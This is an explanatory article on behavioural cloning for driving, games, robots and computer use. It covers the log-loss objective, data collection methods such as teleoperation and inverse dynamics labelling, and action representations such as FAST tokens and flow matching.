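# Behavioural cloning at scale, and language model pretraining as the same method

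## What behavioural cloning is

Behavioural cloning teaches a machine to act by training it to predict what a person did. Someone performs a task while a computer records what they see and how they respond. An engineer then trains a neural network on the recording until it can predict the person's next action fairly well from what the person saw. To use the network, the engineer feeds it live input and has the machine carry out the actions it predicts. The method is a form of imitation learning, in which a machine learns from demonstrations of a task instead of from a score for doing it well.

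Urbančič and Bratko (1995), in *Vedenjsko kloniranje z metodami strojnega učenja*, credit the name "behavioural cloning" to the British computer scientist Donald Michie, who proposed the method as a way to capture skills that experts have but cannot put into words. One early clone flew an aeroplane in a simulator. Three people each flew the same route 30 times, which gave about 90,000 logged events, and a program turned each pilot's log into if-then rules that could take off, follow the route and land (Bain and Sammut, 2001, *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*). Large neural networks have since replaced such rules. According to Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, large-scale robot control now relies mainly on behavioural cloning and related methods. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, trained a single network on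 more than 8,300 hours of people playing video games, and it plays several of them in real time. Developers also pretrain language models with the same objective, except that the model predicts the next word instead of the next movement.

### What the recording contains

A person might drive a car with a camera behind the windscreen while a computer records data several times a second. Each record pairs an observation, o, such as the camera image and the car's speed, with an action, a, which consists of the angle of the steering wheel and the positions of the accelerator and brake. The driver is the demonstrator. One complete drive is a trajectory, a sequence o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on, and the number of actions in it is the horizon, T. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) used ten frames a second in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, and at that rate an hour of driving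 has a horizon of 36,000.

The demonstrator can be a program instead of a person. Codevilla and colleagues recorded 80 hours of simulated driving by an automated driver that had access to the exact map and the position of every other car. The demonstrator also does not have to be good. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, call the demonstrator an expert, as is usual in the field, but their definition does not require the expert to make the best available choices.

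An observation contains only what the equipment recorded. The driver may know things the camera didn't record, such as her destination or a radio report that the bridge is shut.

The network learns a policy, which is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in a situation. The probability of action a given observation o is written π(a | o). On an empty road, a policy for the car might assign 0.9 to holding the wheel straight and divide the remaining 0.1 among small corrections.

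### The objective

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the procedure in four steps: collect demonstrations, choose a form for the policy, choose a loss, and adjust the policy's parameters to make the loss small. In a neural network, the parameters are the weights on its connections, written together as θ. The loss is a number that measures how badly the policy's predictions fit the demonstrations.

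For a policy that outputs probabilities the usual choice is the log loss, also called cross-entropy. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the action the demonstrator actually took. If the model gave that action probability 1, the loss is 0. At probability 0.5 it is 0.69, at 0.01 it is 4.6, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. (The unit is the nat, which is to natural logarithms what the bit is to logarithms in base two.) Training looks for the θ that minimises

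Σ −log π(a | o; θ),

where the sum runs over every recorded pair in every trajectory. In practice a computer takes a batch of pairs, works out how a slight change in each weight would alter the loss, moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats with the next batch.

The logarithm comes from maximum likelihood estimation, a statistical method that here means choosing the policy that makes the recorded drives most probable. The probability of a whole recorded drive under a given policy is the probability that the policy picks the first recorded action, times the probability that the world then produces the second recorded observation, times the probability that the policy picks the second action, and so on to the end. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The terms for the world, which cover how the tyres grip and what other drivers do, do not contain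 θ, so they do not affect which θ is best. Engineers can therefore drop them and train the policy without any model of tyres or traffic. The remaining terms are the sum above with its sign reversed, so minimising the log loss maximises the probability of the recorded drives. Foster and colleagues build their analysis of cloning on this fact.

### Seventy left, thirty right

Suppose that 100 recorded drivers arrive at the same junction and that the camera shows the same picture each time. Seventy turn left and thirty turn right. Let p be the probability that the model gives to turning left. Its average loss per decision is

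−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p).

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which requires 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), and so p = 0.7. The loss there is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204, or about 0.611 nats. It is higher for every other value of p. A model that splits its probability evenly has a loss of 0.693, and one that gives 0.9 to the left turn has a loss of 0.765. A model that is certain of the left turn has an infinite loss, because it gives zero probability to what thirty of the drivers did.

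So the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the proportions in which people acted. The remaining 0.611 nats are the entropy of the drivers' choices, which measures how unpredictable those choices are to anyone who sees only the picture. A bigger network or a longer training run cannot get below that figure on this junction, but more informative observations can. Codevilla and colleagues gave their networks one of four navigation commands ("continue", "straight", "left" or "right") along with the image. If the record included each driver's intended direction, a model could predict all hundred turns and bring the loss close to zero.

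Now suppose the left-hand road ends at a washed-out bridge and all the drivers wanted to reach the town on the right. The minimum stays at 0.7 and 0.3 because no term in the sum depends on where the drivers ended up. A clone that samples its actions from its own probabilities will take the wrong road seven times in ten, and one that always takes its most probable action will take it every time. Cloning captures the distribution of what people do, and whether those actions are the best ones depends on the people.

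Bain and Sammut saw the same property in their flight-simulator clones. The clones' rules linked situations directly to control movements and did not represent a goal. The clones flew the route, but a clone could fail completely in a situation outside the recorded experience, because it could not work out which action would still serve the purpose of the flight.

### Why not learn from results?

Reinforcement learning does take account of where the drivers end up. Here the policy acts, receives a number called a reward after each action, and changes so as to collect more reward in future. In the notation of the survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, the quantity to maximise is

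J(θ) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E denotes the average over trajectories that the policy itself produces. With a reward for reaching the town, a car at the junction would try both roads and settle on the right-hand one, whatever the seventy drivers did.

Training a policy to maximise a reward works better in some settings, but somebody has to write the reward. For driving, it would have to weigh progress against comfort, the law and the safety of a cyclist the car may not have noticed. A policy that maximises a slightly wrong formula can end up behaving in ways nobody wanted. Gao and colleagues give the example of a household robot, whose software can easily compute the distance between two objects but needs other evidence to determine whether a cup is clean. A person can show the robot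 how to wash a cup without defining cleanliness.

Behavioural cloning also needs no exploration, because the policy trains on recordings of a demonstrator who has already avoided most accidents. A policy that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes, so a car meant for public roads can learn this way only in simulation. Even where mistakes do little harm, trial and error takes time. In QT-Opt, a reinforcement learning project cited in the survey, seven robot arms made over 580,000 attempts at grasping objects, which took about 800 robot-hours.

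Foster and colleagues add that training is often much more stable than in reinforcement learning. One reason is that the recording stays fixed while a clone trains on it, whereas in reinforcement learning every change to the policy also changes the data it will collect next. Cloning is also more general. Yue and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning has produced superhuman players of complex games, but usually one game at a time, each with its own training environment and hand-designed reward. Extending cloning to a new game requires more recordings instead.

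Experiments do not settle the matter for either side. The survey reports one comparison, robomimic, in which human demonstrations were enough to solve manipulation tasks that the reinforcement learning methods in the study could not. It also describes HIL-SERL, which starts from 20 to 30 demonstrations and then practises on the real robot, with a person stepping in when needed. Its average success rate was 100%, compared with 49.7% for the imitation baseline. The second result suggests using demonstrations to reach a competent starting point, then using rewards to improve on it where somebody can write a good one.

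### ALVINN

The standard early example of behavioural cloning with a neural network is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network). Starting in the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau developed it at Carnegie Mellon University to steer the Navlab, a Chevrolet van fitted with computers.

Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes a first version of the network trained on 1,200 computer-drawn pictures of roads, each labelled with the correct curve to steer, rather than on a human's driving. It then followed a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. Pomerleau already hoped to train on a human driver instead, but foresaw that the network would need examples of getting back to the middle of the road after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving. The paper also reports that when the road forked, the network might favour two widely different directions, one for each branch, and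 the steering often swung between them. This is the junction problem in a moving vehicle, since both branches were reasonable and nothing committed the network to the one it had favoured a moment before.

The later version did learn from a person. Its network, described in Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, took a 30 by 32 pixel image as input and had five hidden units and thirty output units, which ranged from sharp left to sharp right, with about 5,000 connections in total. Someone drove the van at roughly four miles an hour for about five minutes while the network trained on the current camera image, with the driver's current steering direction as the right answer.

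Training only on the driver's own camera images would have failed, because a competent driver stays in the middle of the road. The network would never have seen the view from half a metre too far to the left, or learned how to correct for it. Pomerleau therefore used software to create the missing views. It shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, moving nearby parts of the picture more than distant ones to keep the perspective correct. For each of the 14 new images, it also adjusted the driver's steering direction to account for the shift. Each original image thus produced fifteen training examples, most of which showed how to recover from being off-centre.

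The other danger was that on a long straight stretch the network would train on hundreds of near-identical images and lose its ability to take a bend. Pomerleau therefore kept a store of 200 road scenes. Each new set of fifteen replaced the ten that the network already predicted best and five chosen at random. The random replacements kept the driver's occasional mistakes from building up in the store. After about fifty rounds, the network could steer along stretches of road it had not been trained on at up to 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed.

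The shifting trick depends on geometry. Nobody performed the corrective movements, but software could calculate them because the right response to being half a metre off course follows from the shape of the road. Few other skills have such a formula. Researchers still use the idea for driving. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes 70,000 frames of human driving seen from positions up to a metre off the driver's line, or turned by a few degrees. In the paper's tests, however, most of the improvement came from corrections at places the network reached when it drove by itself.

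On recorded data, the demonstrator's actions determine every observation, so the model's errors don't affect what it sees next. In a rollout, where the model acts on its own choices, a small error can lead to situations that aren't in the recordings, where further errors are more likely. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference at road junctions. Four leading driving models planned 86 to 95% of turns successfully from recorded frames, but completed only 9 to 68% when they controlled the car in simulators, even under a more lenient rule.

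## How human actions are recorded and labelled

For behavioural cloning, actions are much harder to collect than observations. The internet holds an enormous amount of video of people working and playing games, but most of it shows only the results of what they did, without their movements or key presses. Text does include the actions, because a written page contains every word its author chose. According to *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026), no public stock of robot data compares with the text that language models train on.

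*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) arranges the sources of robot data in layers. Recordings from the robot itself form the top layer. The recorded actions need no conversion, but each hour of recording requires a machine, an operator and someone to reset the scene. Human demonstrations become cheaper to collect further down the pyramid, but software has to reconstruct more of the action.

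### Teleoperated robots

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot throughout a task while a computer logs the camera images, joint positions and commands. Ye and colleagues describe several ways to do this. The operator can move a leader arm, a replica of the robot's arm, and the robot copies its joint angles. If the operator uses a virtual-reality controller instead, software has to convert the position of their hand into joint angles. The operator can also hold the robot and guide it directly. This gives the operator a sense of touch, but their hand may appear in the training images, and it will be absent when the robot works alone.

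Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) released the largest open dataset of this kind, ABC-130K, and their training code with *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*. The dataset contains 134,806 episodes of 195 tasks, such as folding paper planes and taking credit cards out of a wallet. The episodes total 3,553 hours and average about a minute and a half each. Each recording station costs about $8,000 and has two robot arms and three cameras, one above the table and one on each wrist, which take 30 images a second. The dataset also includes 14 numbers for each moment: six joint angles for each arm and the opening of each gripper. An anonymous code identifies the operator, and 1,552 hours have written labels for the stages of the task.

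Teleoperation cannot run faster than real time. Recording 3,553 hours would take one person nearly two years of full-time work, not counting the time needed to put the objects back. Potter adds that operators often cannot feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate work clumsy, and that only a fraction of what they record is useful. ABC-130K is also limited because its operators worked inside white enclosures, though many of the policies trained on it worked outside them.

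Even with a complete log, researchers must choose what to label as the action. The computer records both the position the operator commanded and the position the robot arm reached, which differ when the arm follows commands imperfectly. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, suggest training on the reached positions when the hardware is imprecise, so that the clone does not inherit the original controller's faults.

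### Grippers without a robot

A person can also do the task with a hand-held gripper that has a camera and sensors but no robot attached. The device records how the gripper moved and when it closed, and these become the action. Collectors can take it into kitchens and workshops where a robot would be impractical. The recording contains no joint angles, so software must later find angles that bring a particular robot's gripper to the same places.

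Companies have gathered far more data this way than anyone has by teleoperation, although they report the figures themselves. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, reports 270,000 hours from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, the company takes two and a half days to collect as many hours as ABC-130K contains. The total had passed half a million hours by April 2026, when Generalist announced its next model, GEN-1. People recorded this data with low-cost wearable devices. The company used no robot data in pretraining, then added about one hour of it for each task it tested. Generalist also argues that its recordings are faster and more fluid than teleoperated ones, because teleoperators have to cope with delay, poor visibility and a lack of force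 feedback. Potter's account of teleoperation supports part of this, but Generalist stands to gain from the comparison.

Xiaomi (2026) reports 100,000 hours of gripper recordings from more than 1,700 settings for its model Xiaomi-Robotics-1. That is too much for people to annotate, so the company cut the recordings into short clips and used a vision-language model, which produces text from images, to describe how the gripper and the objects moved in each clip. The second stage of training used more than 7,200 hours that Xiaomi had recorded on real robots in people's homes, along with other robot datasets.

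### Logs from cars and games

Actions are easier to record in cars and computer games, because the controls can already pass through a computer. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, note that online platforms for chess, Go and StarCraft have accumulated large datasets that include the players' actions. Driving logs still contain few recoveries from mistakes, a gap that Pomerleau had to fill for ALVINN.

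For most games, players publish only video, so developers who also want the key presses have to pay people to play with a recorder running. Baker and colleagues, mainly at OpenAI, paid Minecraft players $20 an hour to use a modified copy of the game that saved each frame along with the keyboard and mouse input. They collected about 4,500 hours of play for around $90,000.

### First-person video

The cheapest demonstrations to collect come from a head-worn camera that films a person's hands during ordinary work. The footage contains no commands, so, as *EgoScale* (2026) describes, hand-tracking software estimates the three-dimensional motion of the wrist and fingers, and the policy learns to predict that motion. Human hands move differently from grippers, and *EgoStudy* (2026) points out that this can limit what a robot learns even when the tracking is accurate.

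The video is still useful for training robots. In the EgoMimic experiment, which *HubEgo-100K* (2026) reviews, a policy trained on two hours of robot data and one hour of human data outperformed one trained on three hours of robot data. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) cites a larger project, HumanScale, in which pretraining on human recordings could beat pretraining on the same number of hours of robot recordings. Researchers measured this after further training on a robot, so the result doesn't show that human recordings are enough on their own.

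The following table gives the size of several collections for robot learning.

| Collection | How the action was captured | Hours | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | Teleoperation, one arm | 350 | Ye and colleagues |
| AgiBot World Beta | Teleoperation, two arms | 2,976 | Ye and colleagues |
| ABC-130K | Teleoperation, two arms | 3,553 | Allshire and colleagues |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, pretraining | Grippers without a robot | 100,000 | Xiaomi, own figure |
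| GEN-1, pretraining | Wearable devices | Over 500,000 | Generalist, own figure |
| EgoScale | Hand tracking in first-person video | Over 20,000 | *Open-HumanWAM* |
| Dyna-2 | Human video | 1,000,000 | *Open-HumanWAM* |

### Inferring actions from video

Hand tracking works because the hands are in the picture. In a video of a game or a computer screen, the viewer sees neither the keyboard nor the mouse. Developers fill in the missing actions in three steps:

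1. They pay people to perform the activity while a computer records both the screen and the input. On this small set they train an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action at each moment from what the screen showed before and after it.
2. They run this model over a large collection of ordinary video and store its guesses as if they were recorded actions.
3. They train a policy on the result by behavioural cloning.

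The procedure pays off only if the labelling model needs much less data than the policy. There is a good reason why it should. At time t, the policy has to estimate

π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ),

the probability of each action given everything up to now. The labelling model estimates

p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, …, o_T),

where the observations continue to the end of the clip. At the junction where the drivers split seventy to thirty, the picture alone does not settle which way a driver will turn. A model that also receives the picture from two seconds later, with the left-hand road straight ahead, can identify the turn almost every time. It needs no idea of where the driver wanted to go. It needs only to learn how turning the wheel changes the view, and that is the same for every driver.

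Copying and pasting is a more extreme case. When someone copies a paragraph, the screen may not change at all, and the evidence appears only when the same paragraph turns up somewhere else a minute later. A labelling model can use that evidence, but it can't replace the policy, because the later frames don't exist yet when the policy has to act.

A labelling model can also learn from bad demonstrations. If a robot reaches for a cup and knocks it over, a clone should not copy the attempt, but the recording still shows which command produced which movement. For this reason, the robot labelling model described in *EVO-WAM* (2026) trains on failed attempts as well as successful ones.

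### VPT

Baker and colleagues were the first to apply this procedure to a very large collection of online video. As they explain, Faraz Torabi and others had combined an inverse dynamics model with cloning in 2018, but had trained the inverse dynamics model on the clone's own attempts. That model could not learn to label any part of the task the clone never reached. Baker and colleagues avoided this problem by paying people to play, since the players together visited most of the situations that mattered.

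The best labelling model, trained on 1,962 hours of the paid recordings, correctly identified 90.6% of key presses and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement on recordings outside its training set. It was about a hundred times more data-efficient than a cloning policy the team trained on the same recordings.

The team built the large collection by searching the web for Minecraft videos and rejecting those whose titles or descriptions mentioned, for example, a console version of the game. This left about 270,000 hours. Many of the videos had a channel logo or the player's face in the corner, or showed a different mode of the game. Workers sorted 8,800 still images into usable and unusable, and a classifier trained on their answers cut the collection to about 70,000 hours. Recording that much play at $20 an hour would have cost $1.4 million in pay alone.

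The team then trained a network with half a billion parameters to predict the inferred actions. Training took nine days on 720 graphics processors. The resulting policy could chop down trees, swim, hunt animals and occasionally make a crafting table, which takes a skilled player about 970 consecutive actions. It made an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players.

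Making usable labels took few recorded hours. In a smaller experiment, the team trained several labelling models on different amounts of the paid recordings. Each model labelled the same roughly 3,000 hours of video, and the team cloned a policy from each set of labels. The policies crafted nothing when the labelling model had trained on less than 10 hours of recordings. The crafting rate rose quickly up to 100 hours, which cost about $2,000 to record, and then levelled off.

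The choice of demonstrations also made a large difference. The team trained the cloned network further with the same log loss on smaller, chosen sets of demonstrations, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on videos of people starting a new game raised the number of crafting tables the policy made 2.5-fold. Fine-tuning on recordings of paid players who had ten minutes to build a house raised it 213-fold, and the policy began to make stone tools. The house-building recordings had real key presses and showed a narrower activity, so it is unclear how much of the larger gain came from better labels and how much from more suitable behaviour.

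### Screen recordings

Office work leaves fewer visible traces than Minecraft, where almost every key press moves the view or changes the scene. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to software tutorials on YouTube in *VideoAgentTrek*. They trained one model to detect when each action happened and what type it was, using 154 hours of screen recordings with logged input, and a second to work out details such as where the user clicked or what they typed. To discard lectures and slides, they kept only stretches of video with a visible cursor, which reduced about 10,000 hours to 7,377. They extracted 1.52 million actions from 39,000 videos.

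Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of action. On 23 hours of held-out recordings, the first model found 80% of scrolls, 76% of clicks and 64% of typing, but only 8% of single key presses. When reviewers checked 500 inferred actions from unfamiliar videos, they judged the details plausible for 66% of them. The labels were still useful for pretraining. After identical fine-tuning on human demonstrations, a model pretrained on the videos completed 15.8% of the desktop tasks in the OSWorld-Verified benchmark, compared with 9.3% for a model that was not pretrained on them.

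Lu and colleagues added to every action a short explanation of what the user was trying to do, which no recorder could have captured. A language model wrote each explanation from the narration and the screen before and after the action. The explanations are guesses made with knowledge of the outcome, and the computer-use model trains on them together with the actions.

FDM-1, a computer-use model from 2026, uses the method at a much larger scale. The figures here come from its developer, Standard Intelligence, in *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*. The company trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of screen recordings labelled by contractors, about twenty times as many as VPT used. It then used this model to label 11 million hours of screen video, and trained FDM-1 on part of that video to predict the next key press or mouse movement from the earlier frames and actions.

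The labelling model receives a whole stretch of video with a blank in place of each action. In each of 16 rounds, it estimates all the blanks and fills in those it is most confident about. If the letter K appears in a document, for example, someone almost certainly pressed K. The labels for obvious typing and clicking then help the model label harder cases, such as whether a paragraph that appeared all at once was pasted. According to the company, an earlier version that did not build up the sequence this way often produced typing errors.

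Standard Intelligence also compared the inferred labels with the contractors' recorded actions by training models on each and running them 5,000 times per task at several points in training. The models trained on inferred labels did better than those trained on contractor data at hitting targets with the mouse, operating on-screen controls and a memory test with symbols. They improved more slowly at typing and in tests of verbal understanding, which the company attributes to errors in the inferred labels. This fits the results of Lu and colleagues, whose model had the most trouble with the keyboard, where many key presses leave little trace on the screen, unlike cursor movements, which are visible throughout.

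The comparison suggests that where labelling errors are rare, more video can make up for them. It does not show that an hour of inferred labels is worth more than an hour of real ones, because the video collection was far larger than the set of contractor recordings. The contractor runs ended early because the models had started training on the same recordings again. The company is considering mixing the two kinds of data for larger models.

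### Differences between demonstrators

Real labels can be poor training data too if the people who produced them worked slowly or in conflicting ways. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, using recordings from the robomimic project. Two experienced and two inexperienced operators had teleoperated a simulated robot to place a square nut on a rod. The researchers trained policies on different numbers of demonstrations from each pair and compared how often the policies succeeded within 25 seconds. It took about 62 demonstrations from the inexperienced pair to match the success rate from 40 by the experienced pair, a ratio of 1.55.

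Most of that difference came from speed. The inexperienced operators took 1.93 times as long per demonstration, and their clones were slow too. When the time limit was raised from 25 to 100 seconds, the ratio fell from 1.55 to 1.11. On a second task, moving a can into a bin, it fell only from 1.88 to 1.61, so the clones had other weaknesses there. Slow demonstrations also cost more to record. For the nut task with the 25-second limit, hiring the inexperienced operators saves money only if they earn less than 1/(1.55 × 1.93), or about a third, of the experienced operators' hourly pay.

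Mixing the operators made their demonstrations less useful. It took about 55 demonstrations, half from each pair, to match 40 from the experienced pair, whereas about 49 should have been enough if each demonstration had kept the value it had within its own group. With 100 demonstrations and a limit of 100 seconds, the mixed set gave a success rate of 47%, compared with 52% for the set from the inexperienced operators alone. Adding inexperienced demonstrations to an existing set from experienced operators still improved the policy, so these results don't justify discarding such recordings. The evidence covers only two simulated tasks and four operators.

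Shi and colleagues suggest why mixing demonstrations from different operators can make a policy worse. Suppose two operators making a sandwich move a hand along the same path from the loaf to the plate, one twice as fast as the other. Both start from the same camera image, but one hand travels twice as far in the next second, so the same image is paired with two different actions. The policy has to spread its probability over both, although the difference in speed is irrelevant to the task. Shi and colleagues trained a small model to predict the typical speed for each situation, then stretched or compressed the demonstrations in time to match, without removing differences in path. The average score on four real-robot tasks rose from 0.46 to 0.53, about as much as they had gained from using 2.5 times as much pretraining data.

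Another remedy is to specify which operator the policy should copy. Allshire and colleagues tested this on T-shirt folding, with ten trials per condition. A policy trained on all the operators completed 4 folds. One trained only on the quick, skilful operator who had contributed the most demonstrations completed 2, probably because too little data remained. The researchers then trained on all the operators again, but included each operator's code in the instructions. The policy completed 8 folds when given the skilful operator's code and 5, most of them untidy, when given the code of a slower, less careful operator. Ten trials are few, but the folding style also changed with the code, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

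### Variety and volume

Some kinds of variety in demonstrations help. Shi and colleagues pretrained a policy on each of three equal-sized samples from AgiBot World, a collection of about a million demonstrations on one type of robot, then fine-tuned all three policies on the same test tasks. The policy pretrained on a sample with few settings scored 0.33 on average, and the one pretrained only on the tasks most relevant to the tests scored 0.36. The policy pretrained on a sample spread across every task and setting scored 0.46, even though fewer demonstrations in that sample contained the skills the tests required. Under unfamiliar conditions, variety of settings mattered more than variety of skills.

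The variety of robots in the training data seems to matter less. In the same paper, a model pretrained only on AgiBot World adapted to a different robot slightly better than one pretrained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection from 22 types of robot, with average scores of 0.43 and 0.38 on real tasks. The two collections differ in quality too, so the paper concludes only that a policy can adapt to a new robot without training on many kinds first. It also notes that the developers of OpenVLA, another robot model, got better results after removing the DROID dataset from their training mixture.

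Generalist likewise says that quality and diversity matter more than volume, but its published evidence is limited. The company pretrained models on eight datasets from three suppliers and tested how well they predicted the next action after fine-tuning on three groups of tasks. In each group, the prediction errors of the models pretrained on the best and worst datasets differed by less than 5%. The table of results does not give the datasets' sizes.

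## How a network represents and outputs actions

A recording supplies a target for each moment, but an engineer still has to choose the form of the network's output. For a key press, the network can output one probability per key, and the log loss works as it did at the junction. A steering angle or a joint position can take any value within a range, so no list of options covers it. The simplest solution is to train the network to output a single number close to the recorded one.

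### The averaging problem

Suppose half the drivers on a road pass an obstacle one metre to the left and half pass it one metre to the right. Call these positions −1 and +1, and let the network output a single position, a. Engineers usually train such a network on squared error, which is the square of the distance between the prediction and the recorded value. Its average here is

½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1,

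which is lowest at a = 0. The network outputs zero and the car hits the obstacle, although no driver did.

More training would not help, because the number that minimises squared error is always the average of the targets. Squared error is what the log loss becomes when the policy has to be a single bell curve of fixed width. If the curve has centre m and width s, the negative logarithm of its height at action a is (a − m)²/(2s²) plus a constant. The problem is therefore the shape of the policy, since a single bell curve cannot fit two separate groups of drivers.

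Developers have two main ways to build a policy that can represent several possible actions for the same situation. Some divide the range of actions into pieces and have the network choose among them, much as a language model chooses its next word. Others train a network to turn random noise into an action.

### Actions as tokens

A token is one item from a fixed list, such as a word or part of a word in a language model. An engineer can represent a steering angle as a token by dividing its range into 256 equal bins and giving each bin its own token. The network can then give probability 0.5 to the bin at −1, 0.5 to the bin at +1 and almost nothing to the bins between them. According to *ActionPiece* (2026), the robot models RT-2 and OpenVLA use such bins for each coordinate of the robot's movement.

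The model predicts the coordinates one at a time, each based on the tokens it has already chosen, so its choices can be consistent with each other. For example, if drivers who go left also brake and drivers who go right accelerate, a model that has already chosen "left" can give braking a high probability.

Bins of equal width work badly for mouse movements, which can range from one pixel to the whole screen between two frames. For FDM-1, Standard Intelligence splits each movement into a horizontal and a vertical part, measures each as a fraction of the screen's size, and puts it into one of 49 bins. The bins widen exponentially with the size of the movement, so small movements, which are common, get the narrowest ones. The two axes together allow 2,401 different movements. With every mouse movement, the model also predicts the position of the next click, which helps it aim. Every key press,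 key release and scroll has its own token.

Bins cause more problems when a robot moves many joints at a high rate. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a two-armed shirt-folding robot that needs 14 numbers 50 times a second, or 700 tokens for one second of movement. An arm barely moves in a fiftieth of a second, so most tokens are nearly the same as the corresponding ones a moment earlier. A network can reach a low loss by copying the earlier tokens, without learning much about where the arm should go.

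Pertsch and colleagues reproduced the problem with a small network that had to draw a smooth curve through four given points. They kept the curves the same and changed only how many values the network had to predict for each, from 25 to 800. The error rose steeply with the number of values, until the network just repeated the first value.

Their solution, FAST, compresses a second of movement before the network learns to predict it:

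1. Software scales the values for each joint so that nearly all of them lie between −1 and 1.
2. It rewrites each joint's movement as a sum of cosine waves, using the discrete cosine transform, which also underlies JPEG images. The slow waves describe the overall shape of the movement and the fast waves describe sudden changes.
3. It multiplies the strength of each wave by 10 and rounds the result to a whole number. Most of the fast waves round to zero, because arms usually move smoothly.
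4. It lists these numbers with the slowest waves first, then merges common sequences into single tokens. This last operation is byte-pair encoding, which many language models use to combine letters into longer pieces of text.

To move the robot, software runs the steps in reverse. One second of shirt folding now takes 53 tokens instead of 700. In a dataset with one arm and five actions a second, the reduction is much smaller, from 35 tokens to 20, because there was less repetition to remove. Because the slow waves come first, the network outputs the general shape of a movement before its details, which made rollouts more stable.

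On real robots, policies trained with simple bins made no progress at clearing a table or folding T-shirts, while policies trained with FAST learned to do both. *ActionPiece* lists several newer methods that use a neural network to learn the compression. Pertsch and colleagues compared FAST with one learned method and found FAST as good or better, especially on tasks that needed fast, fine control.

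### Actions from noise

Flow matching avoids bins altogether. During training, a computer takes a recorded action a, draws random noise z from a bell curve centred on zero, picks a time t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

x = t·a + (1 − t)·z.

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the recorded action. A point that travels from z to a in a straight line over this time has velocity a − z. The network receives the mixture, the time and the observation o, and learns to predict that velocity. Its loss, as Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) give it in *Much Ado About Noising*, is

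E‖v(x, t, o) − (a − z)‖²,

where v is the network's prediction, the double bars with the square add up the squared errors over all coordinates, and E is the average over recordings, noise and times.

When the policy acts, it turns fresh noise into an action in small steps. With ten steps, it predicts the velocity, adds a tenth of it to the current value, and repeats this nine more times.

This loss is also a squared error, but the policy can still pass the obstacle on either side because the network averages only over the recordings that could have produced the mixture it receives. At t = 0 the mixture contains no information about the driver, so the predicted velocity points towards the middle. Suppose that at t = 0.5 the value is 0.3. If the noise has a standard deviation of one metre, the probability that the driver went right is 0.77. The average action given that value is 0.54, so the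 predicted velocity points right. The pull towards one side grows stronger as t approaches 1. With a well-trained network and enough steps, noise that starts above zero ends near +1 and noise that starts below zero ends near −1, so the clone passes on each side half the time.

Diffusion models are closely related. They also start from noise and turn it into an action over several steps. Park and Levine describe diffusion and flow matching as the most popular ways to clone behaviour in robotics.

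Both methods produce many numbers at once, which makes them quick to run. Pertsch and colleagues compared two versions of π0, a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, where several of them work. The version that generated actions from noise took about 100 milliseconds to produce a second of movement. The version that predicted FAST tokens took about 750 milliseconds, because it ran a much larger network once for each of 30 to 60 tokens. But the FAST version needed only a fifth of the computing time in training to match the other's performance.

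Some developers combine token prediction with diffusion. Allshire and colleagues trained a large vision-language model to predict FAST tokens, while a small diffusion network used the large model's output to generate the movements. On three real-robot tasks, this policy completed an average of 32.6% of the steps, compared with 11.7% when the large model learned from the diffusion loss instead. A third version, which used the diffusion loss alone but condensed the large model's output into a short summary before passing it on, completed 61.4%. In this experiment, changing the connection between the networks improved performance more than training on tokens did.

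### A challenge to the usual explanation

Many researchers have credited the success of diffusion and flow policies to their ability to represent several separate choices. Pan and colleagues tested this explanation on 28 benchmarks. They suspected that earlier comparisons had given squared-error policies weaker networks, so they trained those policies with the same network designs used for flow policies. The two kinds of policy did about equally well on most tasks. Flow policies did clearly better on only a handful, mainly those that require great precision, such as hanging a tool on a frame.

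The researchers also checked whether the flow policies themselves produce distinct alternative actions in the same situation. In one task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block and can sometimes go round either side. When they sampled many actions from the policy at such a moment, all of them went to the same side. They then had the robot execute the average of 64 sampled actions, which should work very badly if half the samples go left and half go right. Success fell only from 97% to 95% on the pushing task and from 80% to 76% on tool hanging.

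Pan and colleagues think the reason is that the demonstrations are sparse. An observation contains many numbers, so two recordings rarely show different actions in almost the same situation. On the road, one driver might approach the obstacle from slightly further left than another. A network trained with squared error can learn to go left from the first position and right from the second.

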